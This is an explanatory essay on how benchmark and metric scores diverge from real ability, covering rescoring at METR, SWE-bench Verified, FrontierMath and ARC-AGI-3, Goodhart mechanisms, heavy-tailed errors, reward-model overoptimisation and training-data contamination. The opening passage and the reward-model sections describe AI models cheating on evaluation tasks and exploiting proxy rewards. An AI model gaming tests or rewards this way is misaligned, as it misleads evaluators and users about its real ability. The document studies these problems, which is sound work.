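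Legitimate exclusion or rescoring can still produce an unreliable figure. Counting cheats as failures gives a cautious estimate only if the evaluator catches them all. If two of the eight solutions counted as honest in the toy set were undetected cheats, the score should be 30%, not 40%. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change to either could shift the result. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

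The best treatment also depends on the purpose of the score. A customer who wants honest work should treat a cheating run as a failure. Someone assessing danger might worry that this rule, and so the 11.3-hour figure, understates the model's ability, because a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, though not an obvious preference for one figure. A long time horizon would have been good advertising, but it could also have suggested that the model had reached a level of ability that OpenAI's own safety rules define as dangerous. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

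METR has since revised its measurements, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. With more long tasks, losing a few would matter less, but METR would still have to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats.

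### Does an improper change require intent?

An evaluator can bias a score without meaning to by scrutinizing bad scores more than good ones, even if every fault they find is real. Suppose a company's engineers look for faults in the harness only when a score is disappointing. They nearly always find a small one, repair it, run the benchmark again and report the new score. If the system has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, they will rerun the benchmark about half the time, and the reported score will average about 62%.

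One reason to reserve the word "manipulation" for deliberate acts is that the accusation can end careers. Most of the English hospitals with wrong waiting-list figures, for example, were never shown to have falsified them. But outsiders can rarely establish what an evaluator intended, and an honest bias misleads readers just as much. People also find it easy to persuade themselves that an inconvenient result must be an error.

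A better way to separate error from manipulation is to ask whether the result influenced the counting. A clerk who types 57 instead of 75 has made an error, because the result didn't influence the slip. The engineers' two extra points come from a procedure that favours high scores, so they count as measurement manipulation. The remedy is the same as for deliberate exclusions, which is to apply one rule to everything and count again. Intent still matters for deciding whether to blame or punish someone. It also affects what else an auditor should check, since a person who falsified one figure may have falsified others.

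This test is practical because auditors can look for the influence of results without having to know anyone's intentions. Careless errors should raise some scores and lower others. If each error were equally likely to raise or lower a score, ten independent errors would all raise it only about once in 1,000 cases. But a one-sided pattern can have an innocent cause. In some benchmarks, faulty tests reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones, so nearly every honest repair raises scores.

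### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had conflicting interests when it audited SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks from which it had earlier left out 23. It had created the set and advertised its own models' scores on it, but by February 2026 the highest score it cited came from a model made by its rival Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 26, the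 tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI did not examine may contain more. The selection also made tests that accept wrong solutions much harder to find, because such tests would tend to produce passes and few would have ended up among the 138.

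OpenAI also found signs that the tasks had been in models' training data. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the task did not require but the hidden tests did, and correctly stated roughly when the programmers had added it.

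Later scores support the suspicion. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%, but Vals AI listed a model at 97.0% in September 2026, so that model must have passed at least 67 of them. It may have memorized the solutions or guessed the hidden requirements, or some of the tasks may be easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

If OpenAI had deleted the faulty tasks and recalculated everyone's score, it would have failed the third test, because it had found the faults by studying one model's failures. The deletion could also have changed the rankings. Two models that each passed 404 of the 500 tasks would both score 80.8%. If one had passed none of the faulty tasks and the other had passed 31, their scores after the deletion would be 96.7% (404/418) and 89.2% (373/418).

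OpenAI instead stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. This avoids recalculating scores in a way that favours anyone, but it also retired a ranking in which a rival was ahead. I would not infer much about OpenAI's motive from that alone, since the audit exposed faults in OpenAI's own benchmark and evidence against its own model. The replacement it recommended, SWE-Bench Pro, turned out to have many broken tasks too.

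### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI repaired its FrontierMath benchmark and rescored models on it. On 11 May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it promised corrected scores after a human review. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43 of the original 50.

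Epoch keeps two Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the rest, so the removals cut the denominator from 48 to 41. If a model had solved 12 problems and Epoch removed or altered none of them, its score would rise from 25% to 29.3%.

Epoch handled disclosure well. It announced the problem before publishing new scores, gave the corrected benchmark a new version number and kept the old results online. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch's account that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch retested only some notable models at first, so readers must be careful not to compare one model's old score with another's new one.

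It is harder to tell whether the search for errors was neutral. If an AI reviewer flags a problem mainly when its own answer differs from the key, it will tend to miss cases where it and the key are wrong in the same way. Models that make the same mistake would then still be marked correct. The human review could remove false alarms, but it would not find these errors unless people also checked the problems the AI had passed.

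A smaller correction from January 2026 deserves attention because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch had found faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two points. It regraded old answers to the first problem, and the five entries that turned out to be right were all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. For the second, it reran every model that had scored above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem.

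This doesn't show that Epoch favoured its funder. Repairs to very hard problems are most likely to help the strongest models, and Epoch gave rivals above the threshold the same chance. The threshold left out weaker models, but they were unlikely to solve the problem.

Epoch handled connection errors less consistently. It gave Google's Gemini models at least ten retries before marking a problem wrong, but on Tier 4 it went straight to scoring when xAI's Grok 4 hit such errors, citing time pressure. This affected eight of the 48 problems. Grok 4 solved one problem (2%) and would have scored 19% if it had also solved those eight. The inconsistency worked against xAI, which had paid for the evaluation, and Epoch disclosed it.

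### ARC Prize's new baseline

The ARC Prize Foundation changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 on 14 April 2026, 20 days after launching the benchmark. The foundation scores a model on each level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model takes, then squaring the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%.

Under the March rule, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could count for more than 100%. The new baseline is the median player among those who finished the level, and a level can count for up to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible, and players who beat the baseline on nearly every level could still score below 100% because of one weak level.

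Because of the squaring, the baseline can matter a great deal. If the second-best player takes 20 actions, the median player 30 and a model 60, the model's score on that level rises from 11% to 25%. The change had little absolute effect in April, because the models scored so low. The March scores below come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the April scores from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

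| Model | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, and GPT-5.4's score fell. The new rule cannot explain that fall, because an easier baseline and a higher cap cannot lower the score of a given run. The foundation may have rerun the models or changed some environments. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 public games on the same day. Someone may also have dropped the second decimal of 0.26, which would normally round to 0.3. The new order means little in any case, because all of these scores are under 1%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) advised against treating scores below 5% as meaningful on the previous benchmark in the series.

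ARC Prize disclosed the new rule and its reasons, but the revised paper gives only the April scores and labels them as scores "at release". A reader who doesn't know about the March scores couldn't notice the change in order. The rule is also still slightly unclear, because the paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which allows 132%.

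The foundation's interests make deliberate favouritism unlikely. It offers $2 million in prizes and publicises the gap between people and machines, but the new baseline makes that gap look smaller.

The comparison with people is more suspect than the rescoring. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) states that "Humans score 100%", which means that at least two people solved each environment. In the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The human baseline leaves out people who did not finish a level, and ARC Prize also excluded sessions in which participants seemed to make little effort. A model that does not finish a level scores zero for it. This is like a trial that analyses only the patients who followed the treatment in one group and everyone in the other. The human baseline is a fair way to show that people can solve the games, but not to estimate how a typical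 person would score.

By September 2026, the choice of baseline had become important. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and concludes that the model surpassed the human baseline. Under the March rule, Astra would have had to match the second-best player, so the same runs would have scored the same or lower.

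## Why can pursuing an accurately measured proxy defeat the goal?

If nobody miscounts or withholds results, the reported score R always equals M. Any gap between R and the goal V must then come from the proxy itself or from what people do to raise it, as when hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside A&E.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the link between a proxy and its goal can break once someone pushes the proxy upwards:

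- Regressional: a high score reflects the goal plus other things, so anyone who selects for the score also selects for the other things. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so an engineer who picks ever higher sites will eventually leave the range where the rule worked.
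- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other. Pupils who read well tend to own more books, yet a school that hands out books nobody opens will not improve anyone's reading.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims acts on the proxy. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

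Manheim and Garrabrant's causal category also includes a teacher who changes the grades. That is measurement manipulation, so it can't happen if every measurement is correct.

The mechanisms often occur together. For example, the cobra breeders had aims of their own, but they also relied on a causal gap, because killing a bred cobra adds to the count without reducing the number in the wild. The regressional mechanism does the least harm, at least in its simplest form, because it only slows progress towards the goal, while the other three can stop or reverse it.

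### Selection with normal errors

Let the score be M = V + e, where V is the goal and e is everything else the score rewards. Retesting would not remove e, because it is not measurement error. For example, a pupil with a knack for multiple-choice questions benefits from it every time she sits such an exam.

Suppose that V and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. For normal variables, the expected value of V at a given score lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and M divided by the variance of M. Since V and e are independent, the covariance of V with V + e is just var(V), and the variance of M is var(V) + var(e). Therefore

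E[V | M = m] = m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(e))

If the two variances are equal, a candidate with a score of 3 has an expected V of 1.5, because V and e contribute to the score in the same way and each accounts for half of it on average. A candidate with a score of 4 has an expected V of 2. The goal still rises with the score on average, but only by half as much.

For Chatbot Arena, the same fraction gave how much of a top variant's lead was real, and the rest was luck. Here the rest is a lasting feature of the candidate that only a direct check of the goal would reveal.

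Strict selection also weakens the correlation between score and goal. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. If an employer hires only that top 1%, the recruits' average V is 1.9 standard deviations above that of the applicants. But their test scores hardly predict which of them do well, so the employer might wrongly conclude that the test is useless.

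*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a commentary on the four mechanisms, argues that the regressional kind isn't really Goodhart's law, because it only describes the error that any imperfect proxy must have. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to deal with, since anyone who knows the two variances can use the formula to correct the forecast. But the candidate with the highest score is still the best bet after the correction.

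### Errors with heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, an outstanding score suggests a good candidate because huge errors are so rare. The score is no longer good evidence of this if huge errors are much more common than outstanding candidates.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large.

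The table compares two proxies. In both, V is normal with variance 1, and the error e is independent of V and has variance 3. The error is normal in one proxy and follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom in the other. The t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavy tails.

| Score | Expected V with normal error | Expected V with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
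| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed errors, expected V peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards zero, the average for all candidates. A candidate who scores 20 almost certainly has an ordinary V and a very large error. Up to a score of 3, though, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better of the two, so an evaluator who tested it only on ordinary candidates would have no reason for concern.

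Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. As the required score rises without limit, the expected goal returns to its average if:

- the error is independent of the goal;
- the goal has a finite mean;
- the error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail;
- the goal's tail is much thinner, so that the probability of V exceeding t, multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, becomes negligible next to the probability of e exceeding t.

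Under these conditions, the outcome they call catastrophic is no worse than choosing at random. They also proved that the expected goal grows without limit as the required score rises if the error is independent of the goal, the error's tail thins out at least as fast as a normal distribution's, and the goal has a finite mean but no upper limit.

It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the goal, V. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, V is normal with a variance of 1, and only candidates with V between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normal with a variance of 4. The errors have thin tails and average zero at every level of V. Even so, an extreme score nearly always belongs to a candidate in that range with a large error, because candidates with an extreme V are far rarer. The paper gives the limit of expected V as 0 as the score rises, but on these assumptions it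 should be 1, because candidates with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. With either limit, selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving V.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, name the possible outcomes as selection on the score becomes stricter:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It approaches its maximum, and the score stays informative |
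| Benign | It approaches its maximum, although its correlation with the score falls to zero |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

Independent, normally distributed errors give the benign form, and the heavy-tailed errors in the first table give the weak one. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), instead calls the effect weak when the correlation among top scorers is near zero and strong when it is negative. By that definition the heavy-tailed example is strong, because beyond a score of 3 a higher score goes with a lower V.

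Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption of independence. If the goal and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected goal among candidates who score above a high threshold m is roughly

m × (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(e) + 2c)

The result assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Otherwise the fraction can be negative. With var(V) = 1, var(e) = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher scores go with worse outcomes. But this negative correlation would be there from the start, and nobody who had looked at the data would have chosen such a score.

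In a constructed example of the strong form, the least valuable candidates are the most likely to have huge errors. The goal averages 1 and cannot fall below zero. With one choice of constants, selecting only candidates that score above 30 reduces the expected goal to about 0.001. The goal falls faster in this example when the errors have lighter tails, so tail thickness alone does not determine how far the goal falls. The example proves that the strong form is possible, but it is not evidence that the strong form is common.

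El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 and the errors are normally distributed, the score remains informative among top candidates until one is choosing about one in 50 billion. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest choosing no fewer than the top 14%, or about the top half if the correlation is 0.9. These limits are probably more cautious than most users need, since selecting by score can do some good overall even when the score is uninformative about differences among the selected candidates.

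### Two tasks and one bonus

Besides selecting among people, a target can also change what they do. Economists had long explained the limits of performance pay by risk, because a worker paid for results can lose income through bad luck. Yet the frequent use of fixed wages remained puzzling. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation that holds even when the employer has good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. If a job has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a bonus for those tasks draws effort away from the rest.

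Consider a help-desk worker who closes customers' tickets, which her company can count, and writes guides that prevent future problems, which it can't easily measure. On a fixed salary she spends 20 hours a week on each. Suppose that every £1 of bonus per hour of ticket work leads her to spend four more hours on tickets and three fewer on guides. An hour on tickets is worth £30 to the company. The last two columns show the weekly value of her work if an hour on guides is worth £50 or £20:

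| Bonus per ticket hour | Hours on tickets | Hours on guides | Value, guides at £50 | Value, guides at £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 20 | 20 | £1,600 | £1,000 |
| £1 | 24 | 17 | £1,570 | £1,060 |
| £2 | 28 | 14 | £1,540 | £1,120 |
| £5 | 40 | 5 | £1,450 | £1,300 |

With a £5 bonus, she works longer hours and closes twice as many tickets, and the company counts them correctly. If an hour on guides is worth £50, the company is £150 a week worse off even before it pays her £200 in bonuses, so the best bonus is zero. If an hour on guides is worth only £20, the same bonus makes her work worth £300 a week more, which exceeds the £200 the company pays her. The bonus raises the value of her work only if four hours on tickets are worth more than three on guides, which here means an hour on guides must be worth less than £40.

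The argument for weak incentives assumes that she would write some guides without a bonus, perhaps because she takes pride in the work. If she would write none on a fixed salary, a bonus for tickets would not displace any. The argument also assumes that the company cannot measure the guides. Suppose it can, and a bonus for guides has the mirror-image effect. A £5 bonus for both tasks then raises each to 25 hours, and the weekly value rises to £2,000 with guides at £50. Performance pay works well here because it no longer favours one task over the other.

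Bristol Eye Hospital, which met its target for first appointments by delaying follow-ups, resembles the table's bottom row.

### Gaming and improvement

People who respond to a target do not always defeat its purpose. A pupil can raise her exam mark by learning the subject or by learning the examiner's habits, and even if the mark is accurate, both may raise it by the same amount. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models the problem as a game between someone who sets a decision rule and someone who is subject to it. It defines gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage, though it can be hard to say what counts as unintended.

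In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt proposed a causal test to distinguish gaming from improvement. They treat a person's response to a decision rule as an intervention that changes some of the features the rule uses. The change is improvement if it causes a better outcome, and gaming if it raises only the predicted outcome.

For example, a lender finds that 90% of applicants with savings repay their loans, against 80% of those without. It finds the same ten-point gap between people with and without an expensive phone, perhaps because richer people buy such phones. The lender's scoring rule adds the same amount to an applicant's score for either. An applicant who starts saving becomes more likely to repay, because she can use her savings if she loses a pay cheque. One who buys the phone is no better able to repay, and may be worse off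 for having spent the money, but her score rises just as much.

The test requires comparing the same applicant with and without the change, but nobody can observe both, and the lender's records compare different people. Suppose seven of the ten points for savings come from the financial cushion itself, and the other three arise because careful people are more likely to save. If an applicant saves only to please the lender, her chance of repaying rises by seven points, but the lender predicts a rise of ten. Her response is mostly improvement, but the score overstates it, so the difference between gaming and improvement is a matter of degree.

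The lender cannot find the figure of seven from its past applicants' repayment rates, because savings and phones look equally good in them. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), earlier work showed that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal problem of this kind. Solving it usually requires making assumptions about what causes what, or running experiments.

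The causal test also depends on the choice of outcome. Bristol Eye Hospital improved if the outcome is short waits for first appointments, but not if the outcome includes the follow-up patients' sight.

### Over-optimised reward models

Chatbot developers can measure several of these mechanisms in their own systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for human preferences, and this training optimizes heavily for it.

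Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the best-known early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study done at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the goal. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences to serve as proxies.

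The researchers optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot is trained to write answers that score higher on the proxy. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the original model. If P(x) is the new probability of an answer x and Q(x) the old one, the divergence is the sum over all answers of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)), in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold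 score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the gold score over the original model, and the constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2 put the peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers the gain to about 1.16, although the new answers score higher on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

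Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more data, led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation against the proxy than a smaller one, but did not over-optimise more.

Simple regression cannot fully explain the fall in the gold score, because the score would have kept rising if the errors were independent and normal. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the chatbot then writes answers so much longer than any in the data that extra length no longer helps. A causal failure is also possible if informative answers merely tend to be long, since lengthening an answer would not make it more informative.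 The researchers did not think their models were capable enough for the adversarial mechanism, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

Many developers penalise KL divergence from the original model during training, hoping that the reward model stays accurate for answers close to the original ones. Kwa and colleagues proved that developers cannot rely on this if the rewards of the original model's answers have a heavy tail. Suppose that a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A chatbot that gives an answer with a reward of 10,000 once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10 while adding only 0.02 nats of KL divergence. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would add about 50,000 nats. This result does not require independence.

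Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models, however, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards, but a chatbot that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the goal, the gold score should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors were not independent, and that answers with large errors may have features that make them worse. They could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones.

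Some newer training methods learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that these methods also over-optimise, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the goal. Answer length did not fully explain the over-optimisation, since correcting for it did not eliminate the problem and may have made it worse.

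Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the gain. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed that the highest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, their rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either rule, but their rule fit better than the logarithm for the larger proxies.

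If the rule is right, more data adds protection only slowly. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a thousand times as much data supports only about 7 extra nats. The theory predicts that gains level off rather than fall, because it assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data. Real reward models are worse estimates. The researchers also located each peak using the gold score, which a developer working with real people does not have.

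None of these experiments measured human preferences directly. If the gold model's scores don't match those preferences, the chatbot could do worse by human standards than its gold score suggests, even before that score peaks.

### When a proxy stays useful

The heavy-tail theorems describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict. Most decisions are far from that limit, so these results do not show that every target fails. Suppose an employer hires the highest scorer of ten applicants on a test with independent normal errors that vary as much as ability does. On average, the recruit will be 1.09 standard deviations better than a random applicant. An employer who could see true ability would gain 1.54, so the test delivers 71% of the possible benefit.

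A proof that someone could game a metric is also weak evidence that people will find a damaging way to raise the score, or that they will use it. Earlier work cited by Aouad and colleagues found that, under a natural definition, a reward is "unhackable" only if the proxy ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the goal. Almost no practical metric meets that condition.

A proxy remains useful as long as the actions people actually take to raise it help the goal more than they do harm elsewhere. The English four-hour A&E target seems to have met this condition despite the ambulance queues, while the target at Bristol Eye Hospital apparently did not.

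Pursuing a proxy can help the goal at first and harm it as pressure grows. People tend to start with the changes that help most and turn to others when those run out, so a target that has worked for years can start to do harm when someone raises it. Gao and colleagues' chatbots improved by the gold standard before they got worse, and a developer who had stopped at the peak would have kept the benefit. But the proxy score was still rising then, so the developer would have needed other evidence about the goal to know when to stop.

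## How do developers raise benchmark scores without matching gains in ability?

AI developers can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the test questions, on questions that resemble them, or on how to handle multiple-choice questions in general. A school can prepare pupils for an exam in the same three ways. The answers are graded accurately in all three cases, but some of these methods overstate the model's ability much more than others.

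### Training on the test, or on something like it

A model that trained on the test questions may have memorised some of the answers. Suppose it has memorised a random share f of them, and can solve a share p of all the questions by its own ability. Its score is then

f + (1 − f) × p

which is f × (1 − p) higher than p. If two models have each memorised 20% of a test, one that can really solve 60% of the questions scores 68%, and one that can solve 30% scores 44%. The weaker model gains 14 points and the stronger one 8, so contamination also makes the two look closer than they are.

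Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect huge amounts of training text from the web and some of it contains benchmark questions. If the declared rule bars models trained on the questions, a developer who knowingly reports the score anyway is manipulating the measurement. If the rule doesn't mention training, the score is accurate and any gaming is behavioural.

Careful developers search their training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and paraphrases. This kind of search can find a copied question, but it won't flag a training task that only exercises the same skill in the same format.

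*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place. It assumes that training on a task puts the model at the top of that task's ranking and changes nothing else. A public leaderboard has results for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The developer of the median model would have to train it on 13 of those tasks if the leaderboard averages task scores, or on 22 if it averages win rates (the share of rivals that a model beats on each task).

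Some made-up figures show why. Suppose the leading model averages 70%, the developer's model averages 40%, and training on a task raises its score to 100%. The developer then has to train on half the tasks to match the leader. But if models are ranked by the average share of rivals they beat on each task, and the leader beats 95% while the developer's model beats 50%, the developer has to train on nine-tenths of the tasks.

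Outsiders usually can't inspect a developer's training data, so they have to trust what the developer says about it. Branford and Kraft criticise the arrangement behind FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until December 2024, when OpenAI advertised its o3 model's score on the benchmark. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. After complaints in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open and said that it was keeping back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

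The deal gave OpenAI access to the problems and so an opportunity to train on them, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI did so. Branford and Kraft's claim that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" is therefore too strong. Still, access can help even a developer that keeps a promise not to train on the problems, because it can use what it knows about the test to choose other training material.

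*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to choose such material. The researchers scored each of 10 million sampled documents by its similarity to benchmark questions, trained a classifier to predict the scores of billions more, and used the predicted scores to choose which documents to train on. The best matches scored only about 0.5, on a scale where identical texts would score 1, so the method mostly selects related material rather than copies of the test.

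Branford and Kraft report a common assumption that developers get high scores on SWE-bench partly by choosing training examples that closely resemble it, and say that this has effects similar to memorisation. The comparison is only partly fair, because a model trained on thousands of other bugs may be able to fix one that was not in its training data, while a model that has only memorised the 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified can't.

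### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean preparation that draws on knowledge of the test without using its questions. They don't regard this as misconduct, and they include both training on material that resembles the test and practice with its format. For example, the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like questions and answers, and the developers of Llama 3 tested different mixtures of training data to see which did best on benchmarks.

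The researchers wanted to know how much of the apparent progress in language models came from this kind of preparation. They tested 56 base models (models without later training as chatbots), with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and GSM8K's mathematics problems. They then fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computing used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than chance until log C reaches c, and α determines how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same amount of computing. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

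The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and one moved by 21.

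To check the method, researchers gave the extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies then outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and this lead disappeared once both groups received further training. The method can therefore remove an advantage that comes from practice.

Newer models could also have led because they had memorised test questions, so the researchers changed the format while keeping the questions. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all four answers and picks one. In the "cloze" format, it sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model considers the most likely continuation. ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, normally use the cloze format:

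| Questions | Format | Lead of newer models at equal computing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice (standard) | About 7 points |
| MMLU | Cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Cloze (standard) | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Multiple choice | Roughly as large as on MMLU |

Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats. The newer models seem to have led on MMLU mostly because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.

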